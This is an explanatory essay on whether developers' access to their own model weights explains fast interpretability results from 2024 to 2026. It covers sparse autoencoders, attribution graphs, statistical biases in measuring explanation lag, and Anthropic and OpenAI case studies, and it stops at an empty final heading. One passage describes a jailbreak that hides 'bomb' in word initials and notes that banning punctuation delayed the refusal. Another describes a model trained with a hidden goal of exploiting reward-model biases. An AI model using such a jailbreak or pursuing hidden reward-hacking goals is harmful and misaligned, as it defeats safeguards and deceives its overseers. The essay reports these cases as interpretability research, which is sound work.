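# How far developers' access to their own models' weights accounts for fast interpretability results, 2024 to 2026

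## What is being measured, and with which tools

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that define the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and read and change its internal states between input and output, which is called white-box access. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models to themselves. Outsiders have only black-box access to these closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, which include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and so have white-box access to them.

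Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Between 2024 and 2026 they explained several behaviours of language models soon after those behaviours were first reported, and some of the best-known explanations came from the companies that had built the models. These companies had new methods, but they also had their own weights, training data and computing power, which outside researchers (those neither employed nor funded by the model's developer) mostly lacked. Separating the effect of the methods from the effect of these resources requires measuring how quickly the explanations followed the first reports and understanding something of how the methods work.

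### When a behaviour counts as explained

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind most of the tools below, adds the step of working out how the parts interact before testing the hypotheses. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) still builds on the same workflow.

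Testing an explanation matters most, because a part of the network that becomes active whenever a text mentions Texas may play no role in the answer. Researchers therefore intervene by switching the part off (an ablation) or amplifying it, then check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could fail.

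The explanation lag is the time from the first public report of a behaviour to the first causally tested account of the mechanism behind it. This definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as an older case shows.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations can translate the next one. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues reported this ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (individual weights), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples at a time. On 8 March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed a mechanism for it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Eight of them had also co-written the GPT-3 paper and by then worked at Anthropic.

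Attention heads are the units of a model that copy information from one position in a text to another. An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with information about the word before it. The induction head uses those marks to find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and makes that word more likely to come next. If "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, the model is more likely to predict "Sally" after a second "Aunt".

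By these dates the lag is just under two years. But Olsson and colleagues note that people had already seen in-context learning in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which moves the start back. The end could also be earlier, because members of the same group had described the two-head circuit in very small models in 2021, before the preprint of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) came out in September 2022. The end date also depends on how strong the evidence has to be. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, and rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large ones. On a strict reading, they had not yet explained the behaviour in anything like GPT-3.

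*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, in 12 open-weight models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads of one type tend to score fairly high as the other type too. This overlap is a confounder because removing induction heads can lower accuracy by also removing function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell about as little as when they removed random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

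Much of the disagreement comes from defining the behaviour in two ways. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word-piece of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads do matter more in all but the smallest models. There is also evidence on the other side. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, though a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above it. The control was to remove an equal number of other heads at random, which does not rule out the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found.

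If the behaviour to be explained is learning from examples, a researcher could date the explanation to 2023, when the first work on function vectors came out, or to 2025, giving a lag of three to nearly five years. Comparing lags is worth little unless researchers fix the behaviour, the model and the standard of proof in advance.

### From activations to features

The newer tools are easiest to explain with an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital, or it may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin in training, and the output would be the same in both cases.

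The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Two types of layers then update these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process it at each token with many simple units called neurons. All the layers read from and add to a shared running state, the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way, and if there is a Texas step, it must be among them.

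Researchers can rarely find a single neuron that represents a concept such as Texas, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that each tend to correspond to one recognisable concept.

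A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that finds such directions. It takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and from $z$ it rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026):

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Training adjusts the encoder $W_e$, the decoder $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ so that $\hat{h}$ comes close to $h$ while few entries of $z$ are active. The functions $f$ and $g$ are fixed, and the language model does not change. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the full set is the model's feature dictionary. To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most. On the Dallas prompt, they would hope to find an active feature whose most activating texts are all about Texas.

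Feature labels are approximate. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, calls a feature interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and many learned features don't meet that standard. For example, Ameisen and colleagues put one feature in a "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

### From features to a graph

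An SAE can show that a Texas feature is active but gives little help in finding what activated it. An MLP layer sits between one layer's features and the next, and each feature is a blend of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by using a transcoder. While an SAE reconstructs its own input, a transcoder uses a wide set of sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

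Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}$ the output of the model's own MLP there. The encoder computes the feature activations $a^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The decoder then adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers contribute:

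$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. Models often repeat a step across layers, with near-identical features that amplify one another. Because a CLT feature can write to several layers, one feature can replace these repeats. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison on an 18-layer test model, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. The drawback is that the CLT's causal structure may no longer match that of the model it imitates.

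When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest CLT, the top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, adding back the CLT's error at each point and fixing the attention patterns (which token draws on which) at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, and each feature's effect on the next one's input is linear for that prompt.

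That linearity makes the attribution graph possible. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the summed strength of all linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. To take invented numbers, a Texas feature with activation 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. On a prompt where the Texas feature is silent the edge vanishes, however large the virtual weight.

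Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, typically a tenth of the total, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". It also includes a shortcut that skips "Texas".

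So far this is a hypothesis about the replacement model. Researchers test it on the real model by steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction during a run. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some of the agreement between graph and experiment in earlier layers is automatic, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, because the procedure holds the layers before the intervention point at preset values. The evidence to look for is therefore a change in the final output.

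### What the graphs leave out

Because the method freezes attention patterns, its graphs can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the "Aunt Sally" sentence. The graph linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally" but did not show the matching on "Aunt" that produces this output. The newest tools of 2025 therefore miss a mechanism that researchers had described in small models in 2021, which Ameisen and colleagues concede is a regression of sorts. The method fails in the same way on multiple-choice questions, because the model uses attention to choose its answer.

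Reconstruction errors also limit what the graphs can explain. Lindsey and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a graph, the part the CLT fails to reconstruct appears as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no readable meaning. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit features that matter because they were suppressed. The researchers estimated that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

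### Which steps need the weights

| Step | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Record activations | The weights, or a host who runs the model and returns its activations |
| Train an SAE, transcoder or CLT | Recorded activations and compute |
| Label features | Example texts with feature values, which the dictionary's owner can publish |
| Compute virtual weights that hold for every prompt | The dictionary alone |
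| Build an attribution graph | The dictionary and the weights |
| Steer | The dictionary and the weights, or a host who allows changes during a run |

According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, training a dictionary requires only unlabelled activations and orders of magnitude less compute than training the original model. Training one for a large model still takes substantial compute.

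Only the analysis in the fourth row can show how features connect using the dictionary alone. For the routes that bypass attention, the virtual weight is an inner product of the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector, so anyone with the dictionary can calculate it. Many of these weights are noise, because two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Filtering out such pairs requires statistics from running the model. If a company published a closed model's dictionary but not its weights, outsiders could form guesses about mechanisms but not test them. With an open-weight model, outsiders can carry out every step, and a ready-made dictionary saves them from having to train one.

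Such dictionaries and the software to use them became available quickly. Ameisen and colleagues published their method on 27 March 2025. Nine weeks later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. It included demonstrations on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and visitors to the website Neuronpedia could generate graphs without installing anything. Two members of the Anthropic Fellows programme wrote the library with mentors from the company, so they count as a mixed team, meaning outside researchers who work with a developer's staff or funding. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, a Google project.

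So outsiders got the tools in the same years that developers were using them on their own models. If the explanation lag shrank in that period, the reason may be that the methods improved or that the first people to use the tools already had the weights.

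## How developer access can distort a comparison of speed

An average lag can fall without anyone working faster, so it cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. In an invented set of 20 explained behaviours, ten come from before the new tools and ten from after.

| Invented data | Developer cases | Outside cases | Mean lag of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 2, averaging 12 months | 8, averaging 18 months | 16.8 months |
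| After the tools | 8, averaging 12 months | 2, averaging 18 months | 13.2 months |

The mean lag falls by 3.6 months, yet developers still take 12 months and outsiders still take 18. If $p$ is the developers' share of the cases, the mean is

$$\bar{L} = 12p + 18(1-p) = 18 - 6p$$

Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the mean by 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 months, which is the entire drop. The drop therefore comes from a change in who did the work, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the tools.

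The invented data show a form of Simpson's paradox called Yule's Association Paradox, in which an association appears in the pooled data but in none of the subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with people who sleep in their clothes and wake up with headaches. The association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. The paradox can arise only if the grouping factor is related to both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the invented data, developers supply more of the later cases and are also faster. An analyst who has the subgroup figures can correct for this by giving both periods the same mix of the two groups. With half the cases from each group, the mean is 15 months both before and after the tools.

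The error can also hide most of a real improvement. Suppose the tools save everyone three months, so that developers take 9 months instead of 12 and outsiders take 15 instead of 18. If free software also attracts enough outsiders to raise their share of cases from a half to four fifths, the mean falls by only 1.2 months, from 15 to 13.8. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic's free library came out soon after the method.

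### What a developer has that others lack

Separating developers from outsiders corrects the arithmetic but doesn't explain why developers might be faster. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), which discusses what an auditor of an AI system needs to see, distinguishes access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the trained model. Access to the trained model ranges from black-box queries to the weights. Intermediate levels are seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs and being able to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen data). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists access to datasets, computing power, models and user logs as separate problems.

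For interpretability research, being the developer can bring at least seven advantages:

| Advantage | How it could shorten the lag | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Researchers can read and change activations | The weights of open-weight models |
| Ready feature dictionaries | Researchers can skip the training of an SAE or transcoder | Published dictionaries, such as those for Gemma |
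| Compute | Researchers can train larger dictionaries and run more tests | Their own budgets and some free hosted services |
| Training data and checkpoints | Researchers can look for when and from what a behaviour arose | Those of a few fully open models |
| A more capable model | Some behaviours may appear there first | Black-box access |
| Staff | Colleagues know the model and the tools | Their own staff, or a place on a mixed team |
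| Early sight of behaviours | Work can begin before the public report | Usually nothing |

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training.

Developers also differ in how much of their access they share. Google has published Gemma's weights and feature dictionaries, so outsiders studying Gemma start with much of what Google's own staff have, while outsiders studying Claude 3.5 Haiku start with almost none of what Anthropic's staff have. Averaging the two cases into a single effect of being the developer gives a number that may describe neither. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates the same problem in medical statistics with the example of starting to breastfeed, whose effect on an infant's weight depends on how long the mother continues and whether she breastfeeds exclusively.

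### Confounding, mediation and selection

Developers adopted the tools early, and they may also work faster because of their staff and compute. Developer status is then a confounder, a common cause of tool use and speed, when estimating how much the tools shorten the lag. A researcher can control for this by comparing teams of the same status.

Now suppose the researcher wants to know how being the developer affects a team's speed. Developers have their model's weights, which let them run tools that shorten the work. Access to the weights is therefore a mediator, which Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, defines as a variable that transmits a cause's effect. Comparing only teams that have the weights leaves out this part of the developer's advantage.

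The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in medicine. Birth control pills can promote blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of clots. A study that compares only women who did not become pregnant misses this protective effect. Researchers could not detect this mistake from the statistics alone, because a confounder and a mediator can produce the same pattern of associations. Readers therefore can't tell from a table of lags whether to treat access as a confounder or a mediator without knowing how the teams did their work.

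It is also hard to divide the credit for a speed-up between weights and tracing tools, because the tools don't work without weights. Suppose a behaviour takes 18 months to explain with neither, 18 with the tools alone, 16 with the weights alone and 12 with both. The tools' share of the six months saved depends on which the team had first. If it had the weights first, adding the tools saved four months, but if it had the tools first, they saved nothing until the weights arrived and saved all six. Developers had their weights before they had attribution graphs, so the four-month figure is the relevant one for them.

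Selective publication can also distort the comparison, because only published explanations are counted. If developers and outsiders both took 6 months to explain half of all behaviours and 24 months to explain the other half, each group would average 15 months. But if outsiders published everything and developers published only their faster explanations, developers would appear to take 6 months on average and outsiders 15.

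In causal diagrams, publication would be a collider here, a common effect of who did the work and how quickly it went. Bulbulia explains that looking only at cases with the same value of a collider can create an association between its causes where there was none. Adjusting for tools or compute won't remove this bias, because the slow cases are missing from the data. Outsiders also have reasons to leave failures unpublished, so the size and even the direction of the bias depend on which group publishes more selectively. Published success rates, such as Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of about one prompt in four, help a little because they show how often the method fails, but they don't show how many projects a company dropped.

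### Three questions about speed

To make the comparison explicit, let $L(d, t, m)$ be the lag when a team with status $d$ (1 for developer, 0 for outsider) uses tools $t$ (1 for new, 0 for old) on model $m$. Only one of these lags occurs for any given behaviour, so the others must be estimated from comparable cases. Three differences between these lags are of interest, and a negative value for any of them means a shorter lag.

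The effect of the tools, with team and model fixed, is

$$L(d, 1, m) - L(d, 0, m)$$

To estimate how much attribution graphs speed up interpretability work, a researcher would want similar teams to study the same model with and without them. Comparing one team's earlier and later projects is easier but less reliable, because the team gains experience and the behaviours it studies later may be easier or harder to explain.

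The effect of developer status, with tools and model fixed, is

$$L(1, t, m) - L(0, t, m)$$

Google's staff and an outside group could both study Gemma with the same published dictionaries. Any remaining difference in speed would come from other advantages, such as staff, compute and seeing the model's behaviours earlier.

The effect of the whole bundle is

$$L(1, t_D, m_D) - L(0, t_O, m_O)$$

where the subscripts stand for the tools and models that developers and outsiders actually use. Setting Anthropic's work on Claude beside a university group's work on Gemma gives this difference. It is the right one for predicting who will explain the next behaviour first. It is of little use for deciding whether a company should release weights or better software, because it changes everything at once. A plain list of published papers with their lags estimates only this bundled effect. Mixed teams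 fit neither value of $d$ and need a category of their own.

### The missing comparison

More data will not make it possible to estimate the effect of developer status for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the estimate requires the lag of an outside team that traced the same model, and no outside team can do that. Causal inference depends on what statisticians call positivity or overlap, meaning that every group has some chance of receiving each treatment. Bulbulia distinguishes combinations that happen to be missing from the data from those that cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. Tracing a closed model from outside belongs with the impossible cases, although the obstacle is a company's decision rather than anatomy. A company could give outsiders access to its internal systems, but its staff would probably help them too, which would make them a mixed team.

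A treatment's effect is undefined in a group that cannot receive it, according to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025), and restricting the study to cases where both treatment and non-treatment are possible changes the question it answers. A comparison of Google's staff with outsiders on Gemma estimates the developer's advantage on Gemma. Applying that estimate to Claude 3.5 Haiku requires assuming that the two models do not differ in any way that affects the advantage.

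The risk of that assumption depends on the kind of difference. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026) describes two kinds of gap in medical data. A prediction model built on adults may give reasonable results for teenagers if the effect of age continues smoothly. But a model built at a hospital that never treated tumours in a certain part of the throat can't make predictions for patients with those tumours.

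Open-weight models come in many sizes, so researchers could check whether the developer's advantage grows with size and cautiously extend the trend to larger closed models. They couldn't do this for an undisclosed training method that no open model shares, because there would be no trend to extend. It is also unclear which way an estimate from open models would be wrong. Developers' compute might matter more on a large closed model, or their general expertise might matter less there because everyone, including them, finds such a model hard to interpret.

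### When the clock starts and stops

A developer may have known about a behaviour well before the first public report, from which the lag is measured. Suppose a company's staff notice something in January, describe it publicly in July and publish the mechanism in September. The lag is two months, though the work may have taken eight. An outside team that learns of the behaviour in July and also needs eight months will publish the following March, so its lag will be eight months even though it worked just as fast.

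Lead-time bias in cancer research is the reverse of this problem. In an example from *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening*, screening finds a tumour three years early, but the patient dies at the same age as they would have without it. Survival after diagnosis looks three years longer only because it is measured from an earlier date. The lag for developers is measured from too late a date, so it looks too short.

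*Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* describes the usual remedy in medicine, which is to align all groups at a common time zero. For interpretability, that would mean counting from the day each team began work, but papers don't have to give that date. A rougher alternative is to use only behaviours that outsiders reported first. The developer may still have known about them already, but it did not choose the start date.

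If a paper announces a behaviour and its mechanism together, the lag between the two is zero. Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one example, since there was no earlier report of the behaviour. A few such zeros would lower the developers' average even if each project had taken a year. But leaving them out would hide a real benefit of access, because people who can look inside a model may find behaviours that nobody had noticed from its outputs. It seems best to count these cases separately from the average.

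Analysts also need a consistent rule for which publication date ends the count. For the 2022 paper on induction heads, counting to the preprint instead of the original publication adds six months to the lag. If an analyst dates developers' work by a company web page and outsiders' work by a journal, the developers will look faster even if both groups worked at the same speed.

Even when the dates are accurate, the lag between first report and explanation will look short for recent behaviours. A list of explained behaviours drawn up on 1 October 2026 can include one first reported on 1 October 2024 with a lag of up to 24 months, but one first reported on 1 April 2026 only if someone explained it within six months. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes this effect, called right truncation, in early data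 on COVID-19 deaths. In a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020, those whose symptoms began on 20 March had all died in less than 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than five. The average time to death was therefore shorter for the later group even if the disease had not changed.

This bias would make the tools look effective even if they did nothing, and comparing developers only with other developers would not remove it. Seaman and colleagues would ideally start with everyone who has had the first event and wait to see who has the second. For interpretability, that means listing behaviours when they are first reported, including those nobody has explained yet. One could then compare the share explained within 12 months in each period, using only behaviours first reported at least 12 months ago.

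### How open a model has to be

All of this assumes that a developer's explanation of its own closed model counts as an explanation. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are unsuitable for most research on how models behave and why. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure, and they identify three problems with studying one.

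One source of distortion is versioning, because companies sometimes update models without announcing it and retire old ones. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat the work.

Users also cannot reliably tell which part of a commercial chatbot is responsible for what it does. The chatbot is usually a language model plus other parts, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search. If it does well at arithmetic, the reason may be an attached calculator.

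The last is information restriction, meaning that text output leaves out much of what a researcher needs. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water", but the model's single most likely answer doesn't include them. Text output also omits the internal states that mechanistic work depends on.

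Closed models can still provide existence proofs, meaning evidence that at least one system did a certain thing at a certain time. They can also produce solutions that people check by other means, such as mathematical proofs. Measuring a closed model's behaviour or comparing it with other models is possible only in principle, if the company fixes these problems. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models cannot be used for mechanistic interpretability.

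With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it apart from any product, and read its output probabilities and internal states. This is enough for measurement and comparison, but only sometimes for mechanistic interpretability, because some questions concern where a behaviour came from. For instance, a model that answers a puzzle correctly may have seen that puzzle in training.

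Fully open models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also come with their training data, training code and checkpoints. Researchers can search the data for the puzzle or find when in training the behaviour appeared. If a model was trained several times from different random starting points, they can also check whether a finding holds in more than one run. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even this access does not guarantee a sound conclusion, because the study can still be badly designed.

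Michaelov and colleagues' case against closed models is convincing for people who study such models from outside, but it does not carry over directly to the developer. Their proposed checklist for papers applies only to models "trained by anyone other than the authors". Anthropic's researchers can keep using the same version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, separate the model from the product around it and read its activations, so they can avoid all three problems. Readers still have to take the measurements on trust.

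There is a good case that a developer's results still count as evidence if the methods are public. Outsiders can read the method, look for flaws in its logic and run it on open-weight models. If it gives misleading results there, they have reason to doubt its results on the closed model. A claim such as "at least one production model works out the state before it names the capital" also requires much less evidence than a claim about language models in general, because one example is enough to prove it.

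But publishing a method lets others test only the method, not the particular finding. If an outside team finds no such intermediate step in Gemma, either the original result was wrong or the two models differ, and the team cannot tell which. If it does find the step, it has learned something about Gemma and made the claim about Claude more plausible, but has not confirmed it. Retraining a similar model would not settle the matter either, because, as Cen and Alur note, models with the same training data or the same training procedure can behave quite differently.

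One can reasonably treat a well-documented result on a closed model as evidence for a mechanism in that model, but as weak evidence about any other. A comparison of speed would then record two end dates, the first causal test and the first time an independent team repeats that test on the same model. Explanations of open-weight models can reach both, but explanations of closed models can reach the second only if the company gives outsiders access. Using only the first date therefore means accepting developers' closed-model results without a check that outsiders' results on open-weight models can undergo. Using only the second means counting those developer results as unfinished, however quickly they appeared.

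## Developers' case reports on their own models

For closed models, usually only the first of those two dates is available, and it comes from the developer's own report. In the 2024 reports, developers wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had worked on very small models, would also work on commercial ones. These reports did not yet explain how particular behaviours arise.

### Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

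Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model, on 4 March 2024. Eleven weeks later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described features found in the model. Only eight months before that paper, the company's researchers had been testing the method for finding features on a one-layer model.

The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was about 2% in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, leaving the largest with roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million.

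The team also switched features off to see which ones affected the output. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the features with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Reading only the most active features would have missed some of these, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength and the California feature 97th. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly restated the input or the output. Because the SAEs covered only one layer, they could not show how one feature led to another.

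In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. Changes to the training method kept the share of features that never activated down to 7%. To measure how much the dictionary missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues considered that measure too generous, because zeroing the activations does so much harm that even a poor dictionary scores well.

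They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that larger dictionaries need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Templeton and colleagues note that the cost of training scales with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. Taken together, these give

$$\text{cost} \propto n \cdot n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

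so doubling the size of a dictionary roughly triples its cost. A developer with a very large model therefore has a harder job than an outsider with a small one, as well as more resources for doing it.

OpenAI released its code, SAEs for the small open model GPT-2, and a website for browsing GPT-4's features. Outsiders could see which texts activated a GPT-4 feature, but they could not run the GPT-4 SAE on new text or steer the model. Anthropic also published examples of its features, but for safety and competitive reasons it withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some graphs.

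### Ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku went further by tracing how features act on one another. Lindsey and colleagues published it on 27 March 2025, about five months after the company released the model in October 2024. Ameisen and colleagues describe training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Haiku with between 300,000 and 30 million features. The largest run used about 16 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for the largest CLT on their 18-layer research model.

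Haiku's CLTs were trained on a mix of pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns, and fine-tuning data, the smaller, more selective material that turns it into an assistant. The mix mattered for at least one behaviour, refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal-related features in dictionaries trained on pretraining data alone. Outsiders who study open-weight models often lack the developer's fine-tuning data, although they can substitute public collections of conversations.

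The study covers ten behaviours. Four have counterparts in outsiders' work: two-step questions such as the Dallas example, rhyme planning, addition and the recognition of familiar names. The other six show the range of what the method could do on a production model.

In one case study, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the language-independent parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. They had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, adds that the proportion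 of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. An outsider studying only small models might therefore have underestimated the effect.

Another prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word did not appear in the prompt. When researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, the other diagnosis represented in the graph.

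The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. It hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words. The graph showed Haiku assembling the word letter by letter, without using a feature for the whole word or its meaning. Haiku then began to comply and refused only when it started a new sentence. The researchers guessed that banning punctuation would delay the refusal, and the ban did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Anyone with access to the chatbot could have run this test, but the idea for it came from the graph.

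The final case was a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate CLT with 10 million features on this model. One feature that represented these biases was active on all 100 short prompts written as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

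This CLT used only pretraining data, so fine-tuning data is not always necessary. But the researchers already knew the goal, and the pretraining data included invented documents describing the biases. Tracing a known goal takes less time than finding an unknown one, so the case provides little evidence about how long it would take to find an unknown goal.

### The success rate and what it leaves out

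Lindsey and colleagues say openly that the published examples are successes and form a biased sample.

Their success rate of about one in four applies to prompts and doesn't translate directly into a share of behaviours, because a team can try several prompts for each one. If every prompt had an independent chance of one in four, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - 0.75^k$$

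which is 68% for four prompts and 90% for eight. In practice the attempts are not independent. If a behaviour depends on how the model directs its attention, which the graphs do not explain, all eight may fail for the same reason. The ten published behaviours are therefore compatible with a method that works for most behaviours and with one that works for few.

The selection can also make the developers look faster than they are. The Anthropic team could look at many graphs and follow up the readable ones, while an outside team trying to explain one particular behaviour may spend months on it if the graphs are unreadable.

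The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of suppressing them, so it could not adjust the labels to fit the results. The rhyme-planning study, which found that the model plans, began as an attempt to show that it does not. Both facts make the individual findings more credible, but they do not make the sample of behaviours more representative.

### A chain of thought that runs backwards

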